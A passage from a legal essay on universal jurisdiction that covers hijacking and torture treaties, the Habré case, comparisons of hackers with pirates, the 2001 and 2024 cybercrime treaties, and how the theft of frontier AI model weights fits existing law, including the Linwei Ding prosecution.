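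These provisions dealt with the difficulty of obtaining evidence and custody of suspects, which also holds up computer crime cases. The treaty also left room for disagreement. India exempted itself from article 9, China reserved its position on extraditing foreigners, and the Soviet government refused to accept the jurisdiction of the international court of the day. Agreement seems to have been easier because no government wanted to defend forgery and the treaty did not require any government to give up its position on universal jurisdiction.

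### Hijacking, step by step

The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, adopted at The Hague in December 1970, made this kind of cooperation a firm duty. The Commonwealth traces it to September 1968, when the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, asked for a study of hijacking. Representatives of thirteen states prepared a first draft in 1969, and the convention was in force by October 1971, about three years after the assembly's request.

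Under the convention, a person commits the offence if, on board an aircraft in flight, they unlawfully seize or control it by force, threats or other intimidation. The offence also covers attempts and accomplices. A flight lasts from the closing of the external doors after boarding until one is opened to let passengers off. Military, customs and police aircraft are excluded. The convention does not require "private ends", so it covers hijackers with a political cause as well as those who want a ransom, and the drafters did not have to define terrorism.

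Each party must then change its own law to make hijacking punishable by "severe penalties", though the convention sets no minimum. It must also give its courts jurisdiction if the aircraft is registered there, lands there with the suspect still on board, or was leased without a crew to a business based there. Its courts must also have jurisdiction if the suspect is merely present on its territory and it does not extradite them to a state with one of those connections. The United States passed its law in 1974. The law covers people who hijack aircraft abroad and are later found in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Aircraft Piracy Outside the Special Aircraft Jurisdiction of the U.S.*

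If the circumstances warrant it, the state where a suspect is found must take him into custody or otherwise make sure he stays. It must immediately make a preliminary enquiry into the facts and help him contact a representative of his own country. It must also notify the state where the aircraft is registered and the suspect's home state, report its findings to them, and tell them whether it intends to prosecute.

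The last step is the duty to prosecute or extradite, which applies "without exception whatsoever", wherever the hijacking took place. The convention also makes extradition easier by adding hijacking to the extraditable offences in every existing extradition treaty between the parties. Two parties with no such treaty between them may use the convention as one.

The treaty does not rank the states that may want the suspect. A related 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage has the same gap, which caused trouble in the Lockerbie case. Libya maintained that it could investigate the two suspects, who were its nationals, while Britain and the United States demanded that it hand them over. The jurist M. Cherif Bassiouni blames the stalemate, which lasted almost ten years, on unclear treaty rules about whether prosecution or extradition comes first. It ended when the parties compromised on a Scottish court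 in the Netherlands.

### What the duty demands: Belgium v. Senegal

The 1984 Convention against Torture uses nearly the same steps, and the Habré case tested them. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until his overthrow in 1990, then fled and settled in Dakar. Victims filed a complaint against him in Senegal in 2000. Senegal's courts dismissed the case because the legislature had never given them jurisdiction over torture committed abroad, although Senegal had been bound by the convention since 1987.

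A Belgian judge issued a warrant for Habré in 2005, and Belgium asked for his extradition. A court in Dakar held that it could not rule on the request because he was a former head of state. Senegal then referred the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal to try him "on behalf of Africa". Senegal changed its law in 2007 but said it could not pay for a trial, and Belgium sued Senegal in 2009.

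The International Court of Justice held that a state must submit the case to prosecutors whether or not anyone has requested the suspect's extradition. Extraditing the suspect is an option that releases the state from that obligation. The state must begin its inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory. In Habré's case, the Court found that this point came no later than the first complaint, in 2000. Questioning him to establish his identity and inform him of the charges did not count as an inquiry.

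The Court held that neither lack of money nor the referral to the African Union excused Senegal's delay. A regional court's ruling that Senegal could not try Habré in its ordinary courts under the new legislation did not release Senegal from its duty either. The duty covered only acts committed after the convention had come into force for Senegal, though Senegal could also try earlier acts if it wished.

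Belgium did not have to show that Habré had harmed it. The Court reasoned that the parties to the convention have a common interest in preventing torturers from finding refuge, so any party may sue another that shelters one. Judge Skotnikov objected that a common interest does not by itself give each state a right to sue, and that the Court had cited no precedent. He also noted that none of the victims who had complained in Belgium were Belgian at the time of the alleged crimes.

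The Court found by fourteen votes to two that Senegal had broken the convention, and unanimously ordered it to submit Habré's case for prosecution or extradite him. A special court in Dakar, set up with the African Union, convicted Habré in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint. The duty was eventually enforced, but this required a government determined enough to sue and Senegal's prior acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The torture and hijacking conventions both let a state opt out of that jurisdiction when it joins.

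### A treaty crime treated as piracy

The Court described the convention as requiring Senegal to establish "universal jurisdiction" over torture. American judges have been more careful with the term. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), available on Justia, a federal appeals court considered the case of a man who had planted a bomb on a Philippine airliner as a test for attacks on American aircraft. The bomb killed a Japanese passenger. The appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to rely on universal jurisdiction, but it upheld the conviction under an aviation treaty, the statute implementing it and the protective principle.

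Five years later another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. Lei Shi was a Chinese cook on a Taiwanese fishing boat registered in the Seychelles. In March 2002, after what he described as repeated beatings, he stabbed the captain and first mate to death in international waters off Hawaii. He held the boat for two days and set a course for China before the crew overpowered him. The US Coast Guard intercepted the boat, the Seychelles waived jurisdiction, and FBI agents arrested Shi and took him to Honolulu. A jury convicted him under the statute implementing a 1988 treaty on the safety of shipping, and he received 36 years in prison.

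In *United States v. Shi*, Judge O'Scannlain (2008) rejected the argument that the US Constitution required some connection between Shi and the United States. He reasoned that seizing a ship by force met the 1820 definition of piracy as robbery or "forcible depredations" at sea. No connection was necessary, he held, because every state condemns piracy and a pirate therefore has fair warning that any state may try him. He found that the treaty gave the same warning, but accepted in a footnote that it did not itself create universal jurisdiction, because it bound only its parties.

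Nathaniel Smith (2009), in *Piratical Jurisdiction*, accuses the court of stretching the definition of piracy to reach a defendant it could not otherwise have tried. He argues that universal jurisdiction requires states to agree both that certain conduct is wrong and that any state may try it. Both agreements depend on a precise definition of the crime. Without one, a court can label other conduct a universal crime and try it without any link between the case and the court's own state.

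The facts support this objection. Shi took over the boat he was already on, and the main clause of article 101 requires a second vessel. States drew up the 1988 treaty after the *Achille Lauro* hijacking partly because the law of piracy did not clearly cover such takeovers. But Smith goes too far in suggesting that the United States had no other way to try Shi. The treaty and the statute implementing it offered a narrower ground, which the court also cited.

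### Political prosecutions and Belgium's retreat

The main objection to adding crimes to the list is that governments and campaigners will use foreign courts against their political opponents. Sanders argues that there is political risk whenever a state with no link to a crime prosecutes another state's citizen for it, and finds that such trials have been extremely rare.

Belgium is the best-known example. A 1993 law gave its courts jurisdiction over serious war crimes wherever they happened, and a 1999 amendment added genocide and crimes against humanity. The law required no link to Belgium, and victims could start an investigation by complaining directly to a judge. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans living in Belgium of crimes committed during the 1994 genocide.

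Complaints against prominent foreigners followed. Survivors of a 1982 massacre in Beirut filed one against Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister. In 2003 Iraqis filed another against former US president George H. W. Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell over the 1991 bombing of a Baghdad shelter. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that NATO might have to stop meeting in Brussels, and he withheld money for its new headquarters. Belgium repealed the law that August. Its replacement generally requires the suspect or the victim to be Belgian or to live in Belgium, unless a treaty obliges Belgium to act.

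These complaints may have been well founded, and whether serving officials are immune is a separate question. The problem was that anyone could start a case with little burden to themselves, while the Belgian government had to deal with the diplomatic consequences. The repeal also suggests that powerful states can protect their officials in ways that weak states cannot. African governments complained that European judges were singling out Africans, and in 2009 they put universal jurisdiction on the UN General Assembly's agenda. But the old Belgian law also allowed the investigation of Habré to begin, and that investigation survived the repeal.

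Supporters of universal jurisdiction respond by proposing safeguards. One is to require the suspect's presence in the country, as the hijacking convention does. This stops complaints against people who will never go there, but officials who travel could still face them, and evidence may disappear before a suspect arrives.

Another safeguard gives priority to states with a link to the crime, so courts elsewhere can act only if those states do not. This fits the evidence that states prefer to handle their own cases. Someone must still decide whether the home state's investigation is genuine, since a government can open one just to shield a suspect.

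A state can also require a senior prosecutor's consent. Britain did so in 2011 for arrest warrants that private individuals seek in universal jurisdiction cases. An American statute on killing US nationals abroad, which the *Yousef* judgment discusses, similarly requires the attorney general or a senior deputy to certify that the crime was meant to coerce or retaliate against a government or civilians. A consent requirement would have stopped most of the Belgian complaints early. It would also let a government block a well-founded case against an ally's official, so it reduces diplomatic conflict more reliably than it keeps politics out of the decision.

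### Five tests for a new crime

These cases and the writing about them suggest five tests for whether a crime is suited to universal jurisdiction. The tests draw on Kontorovich's list of what made piracy suitable and on Smith's requirement of agreement and precision. They are not a legal rule, and no court applies them as a set.

1. *Shared definition.* States must agree on what the offence is, closely enough for their courts to convict people of it. Hijacking passes because the 1970 convention defines it in a single article, while terrorism in general fails because governments disagree about who is a terrorist.
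2. *Harm to states in common.* The offence must damage many states or something on which they all depend. Counterfeiting passes because a forger can copy any country's money in any other, while a burglary that affects one household fails.
3. *A gap in ordinary jurisdiction.* The states with a link must often be unable or unwilling to hold a trial. Torture passes because the state with the best claim is frequently the torturer's own, while shoplifting fails because the local police and courts can deal with it.
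4. *Offenders no state protects.* A trial must be unlikely to set the court's government against the offender's. Piracy passes because governments rarely defend pirates, while the wartime decisions in the complaint against Bush fail because the American government stood behind them.
5. *Acceptance by states.* States must actually have agreed to the jurisdiction, in a treaty or through their practice. Piracy passes because the Law of the Sea Convention and the Security Council both recognise it, while the slave trade failed in 1926 because other governments rejected Britain's proposal.

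Torture usually fails the fourth test because torturers often work for a government that will defend them, but states still accepted jurisdiction over it. The tests are therefore a better guide to how much resistance a proposal will meet than to whether it can succeed.

Other lawyers ground universal jurisdiction in the gravity of the crime. Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, traces the modern idea of such an enemy to tyrants instead of pirates and connects it with crimes against humanity. He acknowledges that the label is dangerous, since the Jacobins used it to justify summary executions during the French Revolution, and he defends it only where it leads to a fair trial. On a view like his, heinousness would matter most, so torture would be a central case for universal jurisdiction despite the protection torturers receive, and counterfeiting would be a weak one however many states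 it harmed.

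## Cybercrime treaties and the comparison of hackers with pirates

States have written two general treaties on computer crime, one in 2001 and one in 2024. Both require their parties to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it. Neither includes the hijacking convention's duty to prosecute or extradite every suspect, or gives all states a right to try hackers. Some scholars want states to go further and treat hackers like pirates.

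### Two treaties and their members

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, drew up the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in November 2001. The United States helped to draft it and later ratified it. Countries that took no part in the drafting can join by invitation. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, and 13 more states with an invitation to join. Russia and China have not joined.

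The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. By mid-July 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Another 75 signatories, including Russia, China, Britain, France and the European Union, had not ratified it. The United States had not signed.

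All three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime treaty rejected the clause that would let another party sue them at the International Court of Justice. Belgium used a similar clause in another treaty to make Senegal act against Habré. If later parties also reject the clause, the UN treaty's duties will be hard to enforce.

### What the treaties make criminal

The Budapest Convention covers nine kinds of offence. Scher-Zagier classes seven of them as "cyber dependent", meaning they could not exist without computers: unauthorised access, interception, interference with data, interference with systems, misuse of devices, and computer-related forgery and fraud. The other two, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, are "cyber enabled", because computers only make older crimes easier. The first eight offences in the UN treaty match the first eight in the Budapest Convention,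 in the same order. The UN treaty leaves out copyright infringement and adds the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering.

The UN text reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) defines illegal access as intentionally entering all or part of a computer system without right. Interference with a system means seriously hindering its functioning, for example by transmitting or deleting data. Misuse of devices covers making, selling or possessing a hacking tool, intending it to be used for one of the main offences. Authorised security testing is exempt.

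These definitions leave each state a lot of choice. A party may criminalize illegal access only where the intruder broke through security measures or had a dishonest purpose, and data interference only where it causes serious harm. Azerbaijan has adopted all of these limits. A person who looks around an unprotected foreign database out of curiosity could therefore be committing a crime under the law of one party but not another. The Budapest Convention has had the same problem. Rho (2007) noted in *Blackbeards of the Twenty-First Century* that some EU countries protected only secured systems, while others treated an intrusion as a crime only if it caused damage.

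The cybercrime treaties come closer to a shared definition than any international agreement on terrorism does. But they do not define the crime precisely enough for a court in one country to assume that a court in another would convict on the same facts.

### Article 22, clause by clause

In both treaties, article 22 sets out when a party must, or may, give its courts jurisdiction.

| Link to the party | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
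|---|---|---|
| Offence on its territory | Required | Required |
| Offence on its ships or aircraft | Required, unless the party opts out | Required |
| Offender is its national | Required if the act is also a crime where it happened, or happened outside every state's territory; a party may opt out | Optional; also covers stateless residents |
| Victim is its national | Not listed | Optional |
| Offence against the state itself | Not listed | Optional |
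| Suspect is present, and the party refuses extradition only because he is its national | Required | Required |
| Any other suspect who is present and whom the party does not extradite | Not listed | Optional |
| Other grounds in national law | Not excluded | Not excluded, subject to general international law |

The UN treaty also lets a party claim jurisdiction over people who plan abroad to launder money inside its territory. Under both treaties, parties with competing claims should consult each other where appropriate, but neither treaty ranks the claims. The Lockerbie dispute showed how long states can disagree over who should try a case.

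In the earlier example, a hacker from state A sits in B and shuts down a hospital in D, killing a patient from E. If every state concerned had joined the UN treaty and it was in force, B and D would have to give their courts jurisdiction, while A and E could choose whether to do so. Under the Budapest Convention, A would normally have to give its courts jurisdiction too, and E would have to rely on its own law.

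State F, which has no link to the attack, could use only the UN treaty's optional clause on suspects present in its territory. If the hacker went there on holiday and F did not extradite him, F could try him. This is the closest either treaty comes to universal jurisdiction, and by the International Law Commission's reasoning F would be exercising it. But only parties to the treaty can use the clause, and only against a suspect already in their territory. The clause is also standard treaty language, and the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime contains the same one. F would still face Cassese's question of whether it may use such a power against a national of a state that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

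Neither treaty therefore gives all states a right to try hackers. Both set up cooperative jurisdiction, in which most claims belong to states with a link to the crime. Under Article 5, the UN treaty also gives no party the right to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

### When a state refuses to extradite

Many countries do not extradite their own citizens. If the hacker goes home to A, and A refuses to extradite him to D only because he is its national, the UN treaty obliges A to send the case to its prosecutors "without undue delay", but only if D asks it to. The prosecutors must treat the case like any comparable offence under A's law.

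If A refuses for some other reason, the UN treaty does not oblige it to prosecute. The treaty also does not oblige B to prosecute a foreigner whom it declines to hand over, even though the attack began on B's territory. The Budapest Convention goes slightly further, since its duty to prosecute also arises when a state refuses extradition because it considers itself to have jurisdiction. A state that refuses on political grounds can still avoid the duty to prosecute under either treaty.

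The duties in the cybercrime treaties are much weaker than those on hijacking and torture, which apply whatever the reason for refusing extradition and, as the Habré case showed, even if no one has requested it. At least on paper, a hacker can find refuge in ways that a hijacker cannot under the hijacking convention.

The UN treaty makes extradition easier. It adds its offences to existing extradition treaties between the parties, and states that extradite only under a treaty may rely on this one. Azerbaijan has agreed to do so, while Vietnam will do so only with states that do the same. The conduct must normally be a crime in both countries, and a state may refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

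### The dispute over online speech

The negotiators agreed on the hacking offences more easily than on whether the treaty should cover other crimes committed with computers. Russia, which had proposed the treaty, submitted a complete draft in 2021. According to Scher-Zagier, the draft would have required every party to adopt offences including the "justification of terrorism", incitement to subversive activity, and the online humiliation of people because of their ethnicity, language or religion. Another offence covered digital information "capable of being mistaken" for something a user already trusted, even if nobody meant to mislead. India proposed making it a crime to send messages that were "grossly offensive" or meant to cause annoyance.

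The United States, Britain, the EU and others wanted a treaty limited mainly to the Budapest offences. They largely succeeded, and the final text omits the broadest speech offences. The two sides even disagreed over the title, because "cybercrime" suggested the narrower scope and "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes" the wider one. The committee compromised by using a version of both.

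Some broad language survived in the fraud article, which apparently follows a proposal by Singapore. The article covers deception through a computer system that causes someone a loss of property. The deceiver must intend a dishonest gain, but Scher-Zagier fears that national courts could read the article broadly enough to punish political criticism. He imagines China using it against a company that emails a supplier about forced labour and threatens to cancel a contract. That would be a very broad reading of "dishonest gain", but each state's courts would interpret the requirement themselves.

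Democracies also disagree among themselves. A 2003 protocol to the Budapest Convention requires parties to punish racist and xenophobic material online, but only 38 of the convention's 82 parties had joined the protocol by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention Committee.

Cade (2012), in *An Adaptive Approach for an Evolving Crime*, describes how Iranian security forces arrested seventeen young people who had joined a water-pistol fight organised on Facebook. If universal jurisdiction covered "cybercrime" broadly defined, foreign courts might have to hear similar cases. States agree on a narrower group of acts, such as breaking into computers and disabling them, and a proposal for wider jurisdiction would have to keep to those.

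### Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality

Scher-Zagier writes that while the negotiators argued about speech, they paid little attention to the clause that allows jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. He thinks this was a serious mistake. His example is an American journalist working in the United States who finds a badly secured company database and reports that it exposes the personal data of Russian citizens. Russia could charge her with illegal access because the people affected are Russian, then ask Turkey to arrest and extradite her when she passes through Istanbul.

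Scher-Zagier objects that the clause lets one state regulate what foreigners do in their own country, where their own government may permit it. He also objects that it threatens due process, since people cannot easily know which foreign laws apply to them, and that it helps repressive governments obtain foreign assistance. When France adopted an unlimited version of this jurisdiction, its justice minister told parliament in 1989 that it was "manifest imperialism". Scher-Zagier also considers the clause unnecessary because other bases of jurisdiction cover computer crime better.

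The treaty offers the journalist some protection. Turkey could refuse extradition if her conduct was not a crime under Turkish law, or if it believed that Russia was punishing her for her opinions. But the clause on political opinions only allows Turkey to refuse and does not require it to. Deleting the clause on victims would not make her safe, because Russia could argue that the harm to its citizens took place in Russia, and the treaty does not exclude claims under national law.

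The best case for this jurisdiction is that the victim's nationality is easy to establish, while territorial claims depend on where the data happened to be. A person's medical records may be on a server in a country they have never visited, and the company may move them without telling anyone. The victim's government also has a reason to pay for the investigation. In the hospital example, D might refuse to investigate because its own officials had hired the hacker. E would then be the state most likely to seek a trial over its citizen's death.

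Most victims are in their own country when a computer crime harms them, so their state already has a territorial claim. The clause matters mainly for people harmed abroad and data held abroad. Scher-Zagier's fallback proposal, which limits this jurisdiction to violent crimes that all states condemn, would deal with his main worry without giving up much. It would probably let E try the hacker for the patient's death, but would not let Russia try the journalist.

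### The case for treating hackers like pirates

Kelly Gable's article *Cyber-Apocalypse Now* (2010) proposed universal jurisdiction as a deterrent to cyberterrorism. Parker's *Piracy on the Internet High Seas* extended the idea to cybercrime in general. Rho reached a more cautious conclusion in a Chicago law journal comment on whether foreigners could sue hackers in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute. That 1789 law covers civil claims for violations of the law of nations, so she had to consider whether hacking resembles piracy.

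The argument for universal jurisdiction has four premises:

1. Serious computer crime harms states in common, as piracy did.
2. The ordinary bases of jurisdiction let many offenders escape.
3. Cyberspace resembles the high seas, a shared space that no state controls.
4. Offenders would be deterred if any state that caught them could try them.

The case for common harm is strong for the worst attacks. Parker describes the "Love Bug" virus of 2000, which spread from the Philippines and caused about $10 billion in damage, and the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which halted 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day in the United States. He concedes that such crimes are probably not heinous in the way atrocities are. Instead, he relies on Luban's suggestion that the pirate's real offence was to defy the authority of states. He argues that hackers do the same when they cause damage across a border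 and leave at once.

However, Parker's definition covers any crime committed by penetrating or damaging one computer system through another. It would include a student breaking into a school's computer to change a grade, which harms no other state. Rho considers a narrower offence of damaging critical government infrastructure, but worries that a faulty browser sending repeated requests could look like an attack. The treaties avoid this problem by requiring intent. The harm premise therefore supports universal jurisdiction only over a small group of very damaging attacks.

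Parker's example of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is also difficult for him because press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. He asks readers to imagine a private author so that it still counts as crime, but when a government is behind an attack, a state will defend the offenders.

Others treat the worst attacks as crimes that any state may already prosecute. Abdelkarim (2023) argues in *Employing the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) to Impose Universal Jurisdiction Regarding Cyber-Terrorism* that cyberterrorism is a crime against humanity. He also cites Alexandra Perloff-Giles, who compares cyberterrorists with pirates because both threaten international trade. But a crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and few computer attacks do. Any that did would already fall under universal jurisdiction,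 so prosecuting them this way would not require a new crime.

The premise about gaps in ordinary jurisdiction is weaker. Parker argues that territorial rules give too many states a claim, because harmful code passes through or affects many countries, while rules based on nationality or state security cover too few cases. But universal jurisdiction would worsen the first problem by giving every state a claim. His own examples also had an obvious forum. The 2020 attack that halted trading on New Zealand's stock exchange caused harm in New Zealand, and the pipeline hackers caused damage in the United States.

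Rho reports that prosecutors dropped the charges against Onel de Guzman, who wrote the Love Bug, because the Philippines did not then prohibit computer crime. David Smith, who had written the similar Melissa virus in New Jersey, received 20 months in prison. De Guzman escaped because of a gap in Philippine criminal law, and other countries already had a territorial claim to jurisdiction over the damage. The cybercrime treaties directly address such gaps by obliging every party to have the necessary offences in its law.

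### No high seas online

The main objection to comparing hackers with pirates is that every hacker and every server is in some state's territory. Any navy may board a pirate ship on the high seas without intruding on another state, but police who access a foreign server or enter a hacker's flat abroad intrude on the state where it is located. In this respect a hacker is more like a robber in a country's coastal waters. Piracy law can reach people who help from land, as in *United States v. Ali*, but only if the attack they helped was on the high seas, whereas a typical computer attack begins in one state's territory and ends in another's.

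Rho accepts that the hacker is physically in a state's territory, but says he is "not committing his crimes in the physical dimension". A police officer who watched him would see only someone at a computer. That makes hacking hard to detect, but it doesn't put cyberspace outside state control, because the officer's government can still search his flat, seize his computer and order the internet provider to produce its records.

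A better reply is that hackers can escape prosecution as pirates did, even though they operate from different places. Hackers hide behind other people's computers, and some governments will not pursue them. Parker argues that Russia lacks either the legal power or the will to stop attacks from its territory, so the pipeline hackers were as safe there as pirates were on the open sea. If universal jurisdiction exists to prevent impunity, it should apply whether offenders escape prosecution because they are on the high seas or because a government is unwilling to act.

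The comparison of results is fair, but universal jurisdiction is a poor remedy for either cause. Like state F in the hospital example, a distant state is no better placed than the victim's own police to identify the hacker, and it cannot arrest him while he stays in his home country.

An unwilling government also weakens the analogy with piracy. States accepted trials of pirates partly because no government was likely to defend them. Rho applies Kontorovich's six features of piracy to hackers and finds that on this point the hacker is "the exact opposite of a pirate", because he relies on the law of the country where he lives to avoid extradition. The more often governments shelter hackers, the larger the gap in ordinary jurisdiction, and the more likely a foreign trial is to cause a dispute between states.

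Rho finds that hacking, like piracy, threatens many countries and is hard to police. Most states condemn it in general terms but define and punish it differently. She concludes that cybercrime as a whole was not yet an offence under customary law, but would suit universal jurisdiction once states defined it. That conclusion is more favourable to universal jurisdiction than her comparison supports, because a better definition would not stop hackers from seeking their home state's protection.

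Parker expects universal jurisdiction to deter hackers by confining them to the countries that shelter them, since they would risk trial anywhere else. Ordinary extradition already creates much of that risk, as it did for the Russians sent to the United States in the summer of 2026. Universal jurisdiction would add to deterrence only where extradition fails, and the UN treaty's optional clause already covers some of those cases between its parties.

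Cade describes a case in which American courts had a claim to jurisdiction from the start, but investigators had neither the suspects nor the evidence. In 2000 the FBI identified two Russians who had been extorting money from American banks. No treaty provided for their extradition, and the Russian authorities rebuffed a request for help. The FBI invited the men to the United States with false job offers, recorded their passwords as they worked, used the passwords to copy evidence from their servers in Russia, and arrested them.

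Cade proposes giving an international court its own penal code for computer crime. Parker replies that states could refuse to join such a court, leaving hackers with safe havens. Parker's own proposal has the same weakness, since a state that shelters hackers can also refuse to try them.

### Mutual legal assistance

Investigators often lack evidence, so some lawyers would concentrate on getting states to share it. Under mutual legal assistance, one state formally asks another to collect evidence or carry out a search for a criminal case. In *UN Cybercrime Convention*, Abdelkarim (2025) presents this assistance as the practical alternative to universal jurisdiction, two years after he argued for universal jurisdiction over cyberterrorism. He argues that states resist foreign trials as an intrusion on their sovereignty but accept assistance more readily because they have consented to it by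 treaty.

Under the UN treaty, if D's police trace the hospital attack to the server in C, they can ask C's contact point, which must be available at all hours, to have the logs preserved. C must keep them for at least 60 days while D prepares a formal request. If C finds that a company in B carried the traffic, it must quickly give D enough data to identify that company, and D can then approach B. C carries out the formal request under its own law and normally pays the ordinary costs.

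This deals directly with the loss of data that Eurojust and Europol describe. It also covers electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the treaty does not define that crime. Governments could therefore use it for a new offence before agreeing on who may try that offence.

Abdelkarim goes further and endorses the view that assistance can amount to universal jurisdiction by consent. He bases this on the 2023 Ljubljana–The Hague Convention, which helps states cooperate over genocide, war crimes and similar offences. This confuses assistance with jurisdiction, because sending logs to D does not give D a right to hold a trial, and in this example D already has that right. The convention deals with the right to try suspects in a separate article. France and Britain objected to that article's rule on suspects who are merely present in a country, and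 the final text lets states limit the rule by reservation. States are unlikely to be less cautious about hacking than they were about genocide.

Under the UN treaty, C may refuse a request for assistance if it believes that helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". It must consult D before refusing and give its reasons, but a government protecting a hacker can easily do both. Mutual legal assistance therefore does little about hostile states, although it helps with slow or poorly equipped ones.

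Even states willing to cooperate have been slow to ratify the second protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022. The protocol would let investigators ask foreign internet companies directly for information identifying a subscriber. By June 2026, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, and another 48 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention Committee.

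## Theft of frontier model weights

Companies that sell access to a frontier model usually keep its weights to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet. The company can therefore see how people use the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without this supervision.

Model weights are more useful on their own than most trade secrets. Someone who steals the blueprint of a chip still needs a factory to make the chip, whereas the weights are the finished product. The thief needs enough hardware to run them, which is expensive for the largest models, but does not have to repeat the training. The owner cannot get the secret back, because every copy works as well as the original and a court that orders a thief to delete one cannot know how many others exist. Whoever holds the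 weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Three kinds of taking

People use "model theft" for three different acts. An outsider may break into the company's systems and copy the weights. An employee with access may take a copy out of the company. A competitor may put millions of questions to the model through ordinary accounts and train its own model on the answers. This third act, called distillation, gives the competitor's model some of the same abilities, but the competitor never sees the weights.

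| | Break-in | Insider | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The weights | The weights | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Cybercrime treaties | Illegal access | Probably no offence, if the employee had permission to open the file | No offence in itself; evading a block might be one |
| US trade-secret law | Covers it | Covers it | Doubtful |
| US hacking law | Covers it | Probably does not, if the employee had permission | Only if the user got round access controls |

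Both cybercrime treaties cover hacking into a system to steal weights, because the hacker enters without right. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights has a right to access them, so copying them for a rival may not count as illegal access. The UN treaty's fraud article is little help, since it requires a loss of property and the company still has the weights.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a similar limit. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, explains how the Supreme Court read the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court applied it to users who enter a part of the system that is closed to them, but not to users who have a bad reason for looking at information they are allowed to see. A company can therefore bring more insiders under the statute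 by restricting who may open the weights, because an employee who gets around the restriction is in the same legal position as a hacker.

### Trade-secret law across borders

Trade-secret law fits theft by an insider better, but it differs from country to country. The World Trade Organization's 1994 TRIPS agreement requires members to protect trade secrets, but not to criminalize their theft. Article 61 requires criminal penalties only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. It is doubtful that weights qualify for copyright, because a training process, not a human author, sets their values. A member state may therefore leave the theft of weights to civil lawsuits. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an insider who moved to such a state could avoid it.

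The United States criminalises trade-secret theft through two offences created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Under section 1831 of the federal criminal code (title 18), prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. Section 1832 covers commercial theft, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

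Section 1837 extends both offences to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. It does not apply merely because the owner is American.

Suppose an American company keeps a copy of its weights in a Norwegian data centre, and a Norwegian technician with permission to handle the file sells it to a buyer in a third country. If nobody did anything in the United States to further the theft, neither condition is met. The hacking statute can apply to computers abroad whose use affects American commerce, but the technician had permission to use this one. Norway can claim jurisdiction because the theft took place there, but the United States may have no claim under these laws. If a hacker had instead copied the weights from a server in California, the copying would probably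 count as an act in the United States.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The defendant in the best-known prosecution over stolen AI secrets was an insider, though he did not take weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took information about the chips, hardware and software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Business Today (2026) reports that prosecutors produced documents about plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs.

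In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole thousands of pages. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by that government. But the judge found no indication that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

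The trade-secret convictions stood, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

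The case raised no jurisdictional difficulty, because Ding worked for an American company and stood trial in the United States. The prosecution struggled to prove a link to a foreign government, and anyone drafting an international offence would have to decide whether to require one. If they did, prosecutions would often fail for lack of evidence, as the espionage counts did. Without that requirement, the offence could cover any employee who takes valuable files to a competitor, which is hard to present as a concern of every state.

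Ordinary law also allows much heavier sentences when the secrets are dangerous. The Justice Department reports that Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at an American defence contractor, received 87 months in prison for selling trade secrets to a Russian broker. The secrets were components of hacking tools.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

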